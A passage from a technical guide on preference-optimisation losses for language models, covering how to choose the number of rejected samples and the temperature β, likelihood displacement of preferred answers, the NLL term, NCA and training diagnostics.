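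The extra time comes from the additional forward pass. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the additional pass adds about a third to the computation in each step. It adds about a quarter with gradient checkpointing, a memory-saving technique that already repeats the forward pass and that Leng and colleagues used in all their measurements. After the first pass, an S-DPO program could save computation by skipping the second pass for rejected answers with coefficients close to zero, such as the 0.025 in the example, but the gradient would then be approximate.

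### A procedure for choosing K

The following procedure starts small, because the first few extra answers bring most of the gain in most of these experiments.

1. Train the pairwise baseline at least twice with different random seeds. The difference between the runs shows how large a gain has to be before it means anything. For chat data with reward scores, use the best and worst answers as the pair.
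2. For a recommender with random rejected titles, try S-DPO with K = 3. Before going further, measure how often the SFT model gives a random wrong title at least as high a probability as the preferred one. If this is rare, most extra titles will be easy, and selecting three from a larger draw may work better than training on all of them.
3. If K = 3 beats the baseline, try K = 8 and then K = 15. With DMPO, stay at about three titles unless a selection rule removes the easy ones.
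4. For chat, go from two answers to four and then eight, adding preferred and rejected answers together. Leave out answers with scores near the boundary, so that good answers don't end up in the rejected set.
5. Compare the settings by accuracy or win rate on validation data, never by training loss. Give the baseline the same training time as the larger group, since K = 15 processes eight times as many answers per prompt as DPO does.
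6. Choose the smallest K whose score is within the run-to-run difference of the best. If the group doesn't fit in memory, switch to the two-pass method before reducing K.

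## Setting the temperature parameter β

Published values of β for losses with several rejected samples run from 0.01 to 15. Much of that spread comes from differences in answer length and in how each loss handles it, so a value that worked in one paper can be far too high or too low in another setting.

### What β changes in the loss

In DPO's derivation, β sets the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The resulting loss has no separate KL penalty, and β appears there only as a multiplier on each answer's log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

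Let $d$ be the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of a rejected one. The DPO loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta d)$, and it pushes $d$ upwards with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$:

| β | Push at d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 5 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 2.500 | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

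Raising β strengthens the push while the gap is small and weakens it once the gap is large. At the start of training, the push is proportional to β. By a gap of 50, the smallest β gives the strongest push, because the loss curve has already flattened for the larger values of β. This explains why Gupta and colleagues write that gradients shrink as β rises, even though β multiplies the gradient in both DPO and S-DPO. For a fixed gap $d$, the push is greatest when β is about $1.28/d$.

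Adam cancels much of the factor of β that multiplies the DPO gradient, so β mainly affects when the gradient fades. The gradient is also weighted by $\sigma(-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the increase in the log odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 when $d=2.2/\beta$. By then, the odds have risen by a factor of 1.55 at β = 5, 9 at β = 1, and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1.

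With S-DPO, the fading point also depends on K. If all K rejected samples trail by the same gap d, the outer weight falls to 0.1 at $d=\ln(9K)/\beta$. For β = 1, this gap is 2.2 with one rejected sample, 3.3 with three and 4.9 with fifteen. To fade at the same gap as DPO with β = 1, S-DPO would need β = 1.5 for K = 3 and about 2.2 for K = 15. The population optimum doesn't depend on K, but most prompts occur only once in the data, and for those prompts much of the limit on training comes from the fading gradient.

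If the loss includes an NLL term, β also sets the weight of the preference comparison against it, and Adam doesn't remove this effect. In the DPO version that Leng and colleagues use, the comparison initially raises the probability of the preferred answer with weight β/2, and the NLL term does so with weight 1. The two weights are equal at β = 2, and at β = 15 the comparison's weight is 7.5 times as large.

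### How sharply the softmax concentrates

In S-DPO, β also controls how the downward push is divided among the rejected samples. In the earlier worked example, the preferred answer had a log-ratio of 0.5 and the rejected ones had 1.0, 0.0 and −2.0. That example used β = 1. Keeping the log-ratios fixed and changing β gives:

| β | Outer weight | Share of sample at 1.0 | Share of sample at 0.0 | Share of sample at −2.0 |
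|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.736 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.925 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

At β = 0.1, S-DPO weights the three rejected samples almost as evenly as DMPO does. At β = 5, it is nearly equivalent to DPO with only the sample at 1.0, so the other two add computation but contribute almost nothing to the gradient. If the sample at 1.0 is a false negative, it receives nearly all of the gradient that lowers the probability of rejected samples.

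A low β delays this concentration but may not prevent it. The shares depend on β times the differences between log-ratios, and training at a low β can make those differences much larger.

### Sweeps for S-DPO and MPO

Chen and colleagues trained S-DPO with K = 3 on LastFM at β = 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Low values lowered both HR@1 and the valid ratio. They interpret this as the preference signal overwhelming what the model had learned during SFT. Very high values kept the model from learning the ranking. They chose β = 1, but show the results only in charts, for one dataset and one K.

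The limit on how far a title's probability can rise may explain the damage at low β. A title with a reference probability of 0.30 can gain at most 1.2 in log-probability, because its probability can't exceed one. At β = 0.1 and K = 3, the outer weight falls to 0.1 only when the gap reaches 33. Nearly all of that gap must come from lowering the probability of the wrong titles, long after the model has stopped generating them. These updates can also disturb other outputs, which would fit the fall in the valid ratio. At β = 5, by contrast, the weight reaches 0.1 when the odds of the correct title have risen only 1.9 times, so a wrong title that the SFT model made four times as probable as the correct one would still be ahead.

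For chat, Gupta and colleagues recommend much lower values of β, from 0.01 to 0.05. They report that for MPO on Mistral-7B, β = 0.01 matched the AlpacaEval 2 results of higher values with far fewer epochs and smaller learning rates. Their listed settings all use β = 0.01, with learning rates between 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Because β, the learning rate and the number of epochs changed together, this result doesn't show that a lower β is better in itself, but it fits the table of pushes above. At β = 0.01, a gap of 20 reduces the DPO weight only from 0.50 to 0.45, so the loss hardly slows the model down. In a short run, how far the model moves then depends much more on the learning rate and the number of steps than on β.

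### The sweep with length-normalised log-ratios

Leng and colleagues ran the most detailed sweep, trying β = 2, 5, 10 and 15 with the learning rate fixed at 10⁻⁶. They divided each answer's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. The table shows averages for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model over the same 15 benchmarks as in the group-size comparison. The group losses use sixteen answers per prompt, every loss includes the NLL term, and each score comes from the better of two checkpoints.

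| Loss | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one random pair | 48.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 |
| All-pairs DPO | 52.0 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 45.6 |
| Averaged S-DPO | 50.9 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 43.8 |
| MPO | 51.2 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 44.9 |
| Margin (DMPO extended) | 49.8 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.2 |

A poor choice of β can remove nearly all the benefit of the rejected answers. At β = 15, averaged S-DPO scores only 1.1 points above RFT. β also matters more here than the choice of group loss. The best scores of the four group losses differ by at most 1.1 points, while the score of averaged S-DPO varies by 7.1 points across the β values tested.

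Some of the differences between β = 2 and β = 5 come from BBH, where all-pairs DPO loses 20 points and where scores also jumped with group size. Without BBH, all-pairs DPO averages 50.4 at β = 2 and 50.5 at β = 5, and averaged S-DPO falls by 0.6 points instead of 2.7. Between β = 5 and β = 10, both methods' averages fall by more than three points even without BBH, so that decline is not limited to one benchmark.

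The margin loss is the exception, as its best β rose from the lowest value tested to the highest when the group grew from two answers, where the loss is ordinary DPO, to sixteen. This may be because, with sixteen answers, the margin loss compares averages of eight log-ratios. If the errors in the log-ratios are independent, averaging eight of them makes the noise about 2.8 times smaller, so a larger β does less harm. The other losses compare individual answers, and the best β for all-pairs DPO and averaged S-DPO was 2 at both group sizes. Since 2 was the lowest value tested, an even lower one might do better.

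The same sweep gave a different result on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, although the prompts, answers and learning rate were the same. On this model, β = 2 was the worst setting for DPO, MPO and averaged S-DPO. Most of the differences were small, but averaged S-DPO rose from 29.6 at β = 2 to 32.8 at β = 5, compared with 29.8 for RFT.

The score of 32.8 came from step 200. By the end of the run, at step 1,139, the score had fallen to 28.2, with losses of about 20 points on HumanEval+, a coding test, and 16 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. At β = 15, the average stayed near 31 throughout. A lower β therefore worked on this model only with early stopping, and comparing only the final checkpoints would have favoured β = 15.

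### Why the same β means different things

The table shows how much answer length affects the DPO weight, which starts at 0.5. It compares a five-token film title with a 500-token chat answer, assuming that training has raised the log-probability of every token in the preferred answer by 0.1 and left the rejected answer unchanged.

| | Title, 5 tokens | Answer, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in summed log-ratio | 0.5 | 50 |
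| Weight at β = 1 | 0.378 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Weight at β = 0.01 | 0.499 | 0.378 |
| Weight at β = 5, length-normalised | 0.378 | 0.378 |

With β = 1, the loss still trains the model normally on the title but has stopped training it on the chat answer. With β = 0.01, the loss trains the model on the chat answer as it did on the title at β = 1.

Multiplying an ordinary β by the number of tokens gives its length-normalised equivalent. S-DPO's β = 1 for a five-token title and MPO's β = 0.01 for a 500-token answer both become 5, which is within the range that Leng and colleagues tested. Settings that differ by a factor of 100 or 500 can therefore have similar effects.

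The conversion is only a starting point, because it assumes that every token moves in the same direction, so that the gap grows in proportion to length. If the changes at different tokens were independent noise, the gap would grow with the square root of the length, and the gap for the 500-token answer would be 10 times as large as the title's instead of 100 times.

Length normalisation also changes the objective when the answers in a comparison have different lengths. Dividing by length turns the $\beta\log Z(x)$ term in DPO's derivation into $\beta\log Z(x)/|y|$, which no longer cancels. At β = 5, the effective β is 0.05 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer. Normalisation may still be worthwhile, but β is then no longer exactly the weight on the KL penalty.

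The learning rate and the number of epochs determine how large a gap the model reaches, and so whether β has any effect before training ends. The task also matters, because some kinds of text can change a lot without harm, while a recommender must keep producing exact titles.

### Changing β during training

A single β may not suit every comparison if the best value depends on the data. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, tested for this dependence with Pythia models on HH-RLHF. With the original pairs, whose two answers are often close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from about 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected answers with outputs from a small SFT model, making the two answers in each pair easier to tell apart, raising β tended to help.

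Their rule adjusts β once per batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta_0\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]$$

Here $\bar M$ is the average gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers in the batch, computed with the base value $\beta_0$, and $M_0$ is a running average of that gap. α controls the size of the adjustment. With $\beta_0=0.1$ and α = 0.5, a batch whose gap is 0.4 below the running average gets β = 0.08. To limit the influence of outliers, the method also trains on only 80% of each batch, sampled to favour pairs with gaps near the running average.

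The table shows win rates in per cent, judged by GPT-4 against the preferred answers in the dataset:

| Method | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Changing β only | 27.2 | 43.5 | 55.2 |
| Changing β and filtering | 30.2 | 48.7 | 57.1 |

The changing β adds about one point or less on the two smaller models and 3.7 points on the largest. For the smaller models, most of the gain appears only with filtering.

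Setting β separately for each pair did worse than keeping it fixed. When 40% of the pairs were of the easier kind, the win rate was 29.2% for ordinary DPO, 34.9% for the batch rule and 16.8% for the per-pair rule. Wu and colleagues attribute the per-pair rule's poor result to outliers, which get extreme values of β. Unless the program sets a lower limit on β, the formula can even make it negative, which reverses the preference. With α = 0.5, this happens when a pair's gap is more than 2 below the average. Averaging over a batch of 64 pairs makes such values much less likely.

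Hu and colleagues nevertheless set β separately for each rejected title in DynamicPO, but they keep it within fixed limits:

$$\beta=\beta_0\left[1+\alpha\tanh\left(\frac{\delta_p-\delta_n-\gamma}{|\delta_p|+|\delta_n|}\right)\right]$$

The margin $\delta_p$ is the log-probability of the preferred title minus that of the selected wrong title. The margin $\delta_n$ is the log-probability of the selected wrong title minus the average log-probability of the easy wrong titles. A wrong title that is close to the preferred one and far above the easy ones gets a lower β, which lets the model move further on that comparison. With the paper's settings of $\beta_0=1$, α = 0.5 and γ = 6, β stays between 0.5 and 1.5.

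Suppose the easy titles have a typical probability of 0.0005. If the preferred title has a probability of 0.30 and the selected wrong title 0.27, the rule gives β = 0.52. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.01, a pair the model already separates clearly, it gives β = 0.73. β exceeds its base value of 1 only if $\delta_p$ is larger than $\delta_n+6$, which means the preferred title must be more than 400 times as likely as the wrong one. The rule therefore lowers β for most selected titles, whether or not they are ambiguous.

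In the ablation, replacing the rule with a fixed β = 1 lowered HR@1 by 0.7 points on LastFM, 0.5 on Goodreads and 0.8 on Steam. The direction is consistent, but repeated LastFM runs differed by up to two points. Even if the rule's gain is real, a fixed β of about 0.6 might produce it too. Hu and colleagues report that results changed little across a range of α and γ, which also suggests that the exact adjustment matters little.

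DynamicPO also tested β-DPO's rule with its own selection of rejected titles, and performance fell by 0.32%. The fall is too small to show that the rule does harm, but the rule gave no benefit on this task. One likely reason is that DynamicPO has already removed the easy titles, so the remaining comparisons differ less in difficulty.

### A tuning procedure

None of these studies varied β, the number of rejected samples and the learning rate in one grid, so the following procedure relies partly on the calculations above.

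1. Decide first whether to sum or average the log-ratios over tokens. For titles of about five tokens, start at β = 1 with sums. For chat answers of several hundred tokens, start near 0.01 with sums or near 5 with averages. For other lengths, use the conversion above.
2. Hold the learning rate, number of epochs and K fixed, and try the starting value, a third of it and three times it. If the best result is at the edge of the range, extend the range.
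3. Save checkpoints throughout each run and compare the best validation score at each β, not the training loss. For the same model, with a gap of 1, the DPO loss is 0.644 at β = 0.1 and 0.007 at β = 5.
4. Record the log-ratios of preferred and rejected answers separately, before multiplying by β. Implicit rewards are hard to compare across runs because they include β.
5. At the best β, try half and double the learning rate. If the results change much more than they did with β, tune the learning rate and stopping point first.
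6. Repeat a short sweep after changing the loss, the base model, K, or the source or sampling temperature of the rejected answers. When raising K in S-DPO, include a higher β in the sweep.
7. Try a changing β last, and compare it with a fixed β equal to the average value that the rule produces.

When β is too low, the validation score often peaks early and then falls, as it did for averaged S-DPO on the Gemma model. In a recommender, the valid ratio drops and the log-probabilities of wrong titles keep falling long after the model has stopped choosing them. The average weight on the comparisons stays near its starting value even after the model has moved far from the reference. A lower learning rate or earlier stopping can give some of the same improvement as a higher β.

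When β is too high, the weights fall close to zero early in training, while the log-ratios are still small. The model keeps making the SFT model's mistakes, and extra epochs change little. With an NLL term, the score may settle near that of RFT, because most of the gradient then comes from the NLL term. A high β can also produce a very low training loss when the model has barely changed, so a developer who watches only the loss may think the model has learned the preferences.

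## Keeping the preferred answer likely during training

A preference loss can also be low when the model has moved a long way and the preferred answer has become less likely. The loss depends only on differences between answers, so it can keep falling while this happens. The SFT loss, in contrast, rises whenever the preferred answers become less likely on average.

### The same margin from opposite movements

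Suppose the reference model gives each answer in a pair a log-probability of −50. The table shows two models that DPO could produce at β = 0.1.

| | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred answer | −50 | −45 | −60 |
| Log-probability of rejected answer | −50 | −65 | −80 |
| Margin | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| SFT loss on preferred answer | 50 | 45 | 60 |

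Adding the same amount to every implicit reward for a prompt doesn't change the DPO, S-DPO, DMPO or MPO loss. Two models can therefore have the same DPO loss even if one is 148 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer and the other is about 22,000 times less likely than the reference model to write it.

The DPO gradient does contain an upward push on the preferred answer. That answer can still fall because all answers share the network's parameters, so pushing one answer down moves the others too. Write $g_w$ and $g_i$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred answer and of rejected sample $i$. A small S-DPO step of size $\eta$ on one prompt changes the preferred answer by approximately

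$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\beta w\Big(\|g_w\|^2-\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i\,g_w\cdot g_i\Big)$$

where $w$ is the outer weight and $s_i$ are the shares from the S-DPO gradient. If the rejected samples' gradients point in much the same direction as $g_w$ and are larger, the bracket is negative and the preferred answer becomes less likely. The corresponding change under SFT is $\eta\|g_w\|^2$, which is never negative.

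### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They describe it as benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. They first ran SFT on the preferred tokens, then trained with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

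In a made-up example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes "Yes" more likely. Suppose one direction in the model's internal representation runs from negative to positive words, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Their starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. Training moves the model's internal state along the difference between "No" and "Never", which is +1, and so towards "Yes". A move of two units changes the three logits by −4, −2 and +2. The log-odds of "No" against "Never" improve by 2, as the loss requires, but the probability of "No" falls to 0.13 and that of "Yes" rises to 0.86. The example keeps the words' positions fixed, whereas real training also moves them.

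For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the hidden vectors that the model computes at each token. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the bracket above for K = 1, with the sign reversed. Training on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs made the preferred answers much less likely when the pairs had high scores, and more likely when they had low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the falls in likelihood. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, because hidden vectors from different answers usually have positive inner products and a longer answer adds more of these products.

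Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used pairs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own answers to train it to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second mechanism, the squeezing effect, to explain why running DPO for too long on fixed answers makes even the desired ones less likely. Lowering one token's probability raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable token gains most. If a model assigns 70% to its most probable token, 20% to the preferred token, 10% to a third token and 0.01% to the rejected token, a gradient step of size 1 that only pushes the rejected token down changes the first three to 80%, 14% and 6%. The distribution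 sharpens even though the rejected token had almost no probability to redistribute. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies the effect in this kind of simple classification model and notes that several of the model's predictions also appear in real fine-tuning.

When the preferred and rejected tokens compete at the same position, DPO's upward push on the preferred token exactly cancels the side effect that pushing down the rejected token has on the other tokens' logits. The two effects no longer cancel once the answers have diverged, because most tokens of the rejected answer then follow text that the preferred answer doesn't contain. Squeezing can therefore be much greater in long answers than in short titles.

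*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured changes in log-probability on Pythia-410M, trained on HH-RLHF. The log-probability fell by 11.90 for the preferred answers and by 26.35 for the rejected answers, but rose by 5.85 for the model's most probable output. The margin between preferred and rejected answers grew by 14.45, so training would look successful if judged by the margin alone.

Rejected samples can cause problems when they are very close to the preferred answer or very easy to reject. Displacement is worst when the two answers have similar representations. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to easy negatives, because DPO's shrinking weight often doesn't fully suppress their gradient.

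### When a fall is harmless

The average log-probability of preferred answers is expected to fall somewhat even when training goes well. If SFT has learned the distribution of preferred answers exactly, this average is already as high as possible, so any later change to the model's distribution lowers it by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. In the earlier film example, S-DPO with β = 1 and uniformly drawn rejected titles lowers the average log-probability of the films users choose by 0.06, even though it raises the hit rate from sampled titles.

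This calculation predicts a small average fall on test data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement there as well as on training data, and calls this counter-intuitive. A single answer's probability can also fall for a good reason. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises an answer's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the model implies. An answer whose implied chance is already too high should therefore lose probability, even if it won its only comparison in the dataset.

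### Whether extra rejected samples help or hurt

For any K, S-DPO gives the rejected samples a combined weight equal to that of the preferred answer. With randomly drawn samples, the bracket in the formula above therefore has the same expected value at the first step for K = 1 and K = 15. But extra samples make the gradient steadier and the outer weight larger, so the model changes faster, whether the preferred answer is becoming more or less likely.

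The published results conflict. Chen and colleagues suggest that S-DPO could reduce the decline in likelihood seen with DPO, because the preferred titles' implicit rewards kept rising on LastFM. With a frozen reference model, rising rewards mean that the titles became more likely.

When Leng and colleagues removed the NLL term, training with several of the group losses collapsed after early gains. The table gives average scores on 15 benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model in their offline experiment, at β = 2. The SFT model scored 39.0 before the experiment.

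| Loss | Best checkpoint without NLL | Last step without NLL | Last step with NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one random pair | 45.8 (step 1,100) | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| All-pairs DPO | 45.7 (step 300) | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| Averaged S-DPO | 46.1 (step 300) | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| MPO | 42.7 (step 300) | 4.5 | 51.2 |
| Margin (DMPO extended) | 42.2 (step 200) | 2.1 | 47.8 |

The margin model scored zero on every mathematics, reasoning and coding benchmark by the last step. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, single-pair DPO without the NLL term lowered the score from 27.9 to 24.1, and the group losses lowered it to between 8.6 and 17.5.

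The groups held eight preferred and eight rejected answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the rejected ones caused the collapse. All-pairs DPO has the same expected gradient as DPO with a random pair, so it probably collapses because its parameters move faster. Adam takes larger effective steps when successive gradients point in similar directions. Single-pair DPO might also collapse if trained for longer.

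Several differences between the two studies could explain why the preferred titles rose on LastFM while the chat and mathematics models collapsed. No study has tested these explanations, so they are inferences:

- **Where the probability can go.** After SFT, a recommender gives most of its probability to the 20 or so titles in the prompt. When the wrong titles lose probability, the correct one is a likely place for it to go. A long chat answer starts with a tiny probability, and countless other texts can absorb what it loses.
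- **Shared text.** Titles usually differ within the first few tokens, where the side effects of the two pushes cancel. Answers of hundreds or thousands of tokens diverge early and then offer many positions for squeezing.
- **Sensitivity to small faults.** If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the answer, a five-token title survives 99.5% of the time and a 2,000-token solution only 14% of the time. The same damage could be invisible in HR@1 and ruinous in mathematics.
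- **The value of β.** The runs that collapsed used β = 2 with length normalisation, well below the equivalent of S-DPO's setting for titles (about 5), so the model could move further before the gradient faded.

A direct test would hold the preferred answers, β and training time fixed, vary only K, and record the preferred answers' log-probabilities for both short titles and long solutions.

### The NLL term

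The simplest remedy is to put SFT back into the loss. With a coefficient λ, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big]$$

The extra term distinguishes model A from model B in the first table, because it adds a cost when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Leng and colleagues tried only λ = 0 and λ = 1. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, from their online mathematics experiment, where RFT scored 43.1:

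| Loss | Without NLL | With NLL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.5 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| All-pairs DPO | 45.9 | 46.6 | 0.7 |
| Margin (DMPO extended) | 46.6 | 47.6 | 1.0 |
| MPO | 45.6 | 47.6 | 2.0 |
| Averaged S-DPO | 44.1 | 47.3 | 3.2 |

All five losses scored higher with the NLL term, although the smallest differences could be noise between runs. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect any later collapse. Even without the NLL term, the group losses beat RFT by 1.0 to 3.5 points, so the wrong answers were useful too.

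The protection depends on β as well as λ. With one rejected answer and length-normalised log-ratios, a small step raises the preferred answer as long as

$$\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2}<1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta w}$$

where the gradients are now those of the average log-probability per token. Without the term, the limit is 1. With λ = 1, it is 2 at the start of training for β = 2, but only 1.13 for β = 15. The limit rises as the weight $w$ shrinks, so the term protects the preferred answer better once the model has separated the pair.

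The effect of a coefficient also depends on whether each part of the loss sums or averages over tokens. For a 500-token answer and DPO with summed log-ratios at β = 0.1, an NLL term with λ = 1 adds 4% to DPO's initial push on the preferred answer if it is averaged over tokens, but is 20 times as strong as that push if it is summed.

Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers can also make a chat model worse. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with length-normalised DPO on its own answers. Adding the loss lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 as the judge, but only from 61.4% to 60.4% with Llama3-70B.

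Imitation may have helped little there because each preferred answer was just the best of five samples from a model that was already good at chat. Leng and colleagues' online preferred answers also came from the model being trained, but they had been confirmed correct against an answer key. The term is therefore a sensible default for mathematics and for long training runs on groups of answers. For chat, it needs a separate comparison that includes at least one value of λ between 0 and 1.

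A model trained with an NLL term can still change in other ways. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that under length-normalised DPO with such a term, the implicit reward of the preferred answers stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while that of the rejected answers fell to −14.2. Nearly all of the gap between them came from the fall in the rejected answers' reward, and the model still got worse at some tasks.

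### NCA and absolute likelihood

Chen, He and colleagues proposed a second loss alongside InfoNCA, called NCA, which fixes the level of each implicit reward as well as the differences. Where InfoNCA's classifier compares several answers, NCA's sees one answer at a time and must decide whether it came from the ideal model or the reference model. The classifier's probability for the ideal model is $\sigma(\hat r)$, which depends on the answer's own implicit reward and not on any comparison. With one preferred answer and K rejected ones, the loss is

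$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w)+\frac{1}{K+1}\Big(\log\sigma(-\hat r_w)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big)\Big]$$

The first term raises the likelihood of the preferred answer, and the other terms slightly lower the likelihood of every answer, including the preferred one. For the preferred answer, these effects cancel at $\hat r_w=\ln(K+1)$, which is 0.69 for a pair and 1.39 for K = 3. Below that value, the loss always pushes the preferred answer's likelihood up. In the first table, the NCA loss starts at 1.386, falls to 1.062 for model A and rises to 1.494 for model B, so model B is worse by this measure than at the start.

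In theory, a model trained with β below 1 can only approximate NCA's ideal solution. That solution requires $e^{\hat r}$ to average exactly one over the reference model's answers. The average is always one at β = 1, but at a smaller β it is below one for any model that differs from the reference.

NCA helped most on reasoning. Chen, He and colleagues trained two Mistral models on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. The table gives the average over eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks.

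| Model | SFT | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The larger model had already been trained on UltraInteract's preferred answers with SFT, so its 1.6-point gain over SFT is the better estimate of what NCA adds to imitation. The smaller model had not, so some of its 11-point gain may come from learning those answers. During training, the preferred answers became more likely with NCA and less likely with DPO.

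In chat, keeping the preferred answer likely brought no clear benefit. With InfoNCA, as with DPO, the preferred answer's likelihood falls during training. Yet when both methods used all four scored answers per UltraFeedback prompt, InfoNCA scored 92.4% on AlpacaEval and 7.63 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 90.3% and 7.52 for NCA. This fits a view that displacement is often harmless in chat, where many different replies are equally good. Chen, He and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and coding, where good answers are rare and staying close to them matters. Their reasoning tests used only pairs, so they don't show how NCA compares with S-DPO or MPO when there are several wrong solutions.

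### Higher β, early stopping and data selection

Raising β limits how far the model moves without changing the direction of the first step. In the first table, a margin of 20 at β = 0.1 gives the same DPO weight as a margin of 2 at β = 1. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls in proportion to the margin, model B's would fall by 1 instead of 10 before reaching that weight. However, the model also learns less from each comparison.

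Early stopping keeps the gains made before a collapse but doesn't replace the NLL term. In Leng and colleagues' offline runs on Olmo, group losses trained without the term reached their best checkpoints in the first 300 of 1,139 steps. Those checkpoints scored about five to eight points below the best ones trained with the term at the same β.

When the preferred and rejected answers are too similar, changing the data can work better than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusals more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again. This filtering discards at least 85% of the dataset, so for safety data it may be better to pair each refusal with a harmful answer from the start.

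Other proposals weaken or reshape the training signal that makes rejected answers less likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this signal may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT. A method that removes most of it could therefore keep the preferred answer likely but lose the benefit of using rejected samples.

### What to log during training

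Use a fixed set of held-out prompts and record the following at every checkpoint, starting with the SFT model:

1. **Log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers, separately.** Report them per token and relative to the reference model. Include the lowest tenth as well as the mean, because an average can hide a severe fall in some answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found such a fall in a significant portion of 92,900 preferred summaries after one epoch of DPO.
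2. **Valid ratio, for a recommender.** It is also cheap to add up the model's probabilities for all the listed titles. If the sum falls, probability is leaking to text outside the list, often before greedy decoding produces an invalid title.
3. **Answer length.** Record the average and the share of answers that reach the length limit. A sudden rise in that share often means that the model has started to repeat itself.
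4. **Task accuracy or win rate.** Measure it often enough to catch an early peak; every 100 steps would have been enough in the offline runs above. Read a few sampled answers too, since they show directly where the probability has gone.

The combination of these measurements matters more than any one of them:

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Task accuracy | Likely explanation | First response |
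|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable or rising | Falling | Rising | Training is working | Continue |
| Falling slightly | Falling | Rising | Probability is moving to other good answers | Continue and read samples |
| Falling steadily | Falling faster | Falling | Harmful displacement or squeezing | Return to the best checkpoint, then add or strengthen the NLL term |
| Stable | Falling very far | Falling | The NLL term protects the preferred answers but not other abilities | Raise β or stop earlier |

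## Whether the gain holds across architectures and model sizes

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few open models with about 7 billion parameters. The main tests on other models come from Chen, Leng, Hu and their colleagues. All the language models in these tests are dense decoder-only transformers, which generate one token at a time and use every parameter for each token, so "architecture" here mostly means model family, which covers the pre-training text, the tokeniser and smaller design choices.

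### S-DPO on three more base models

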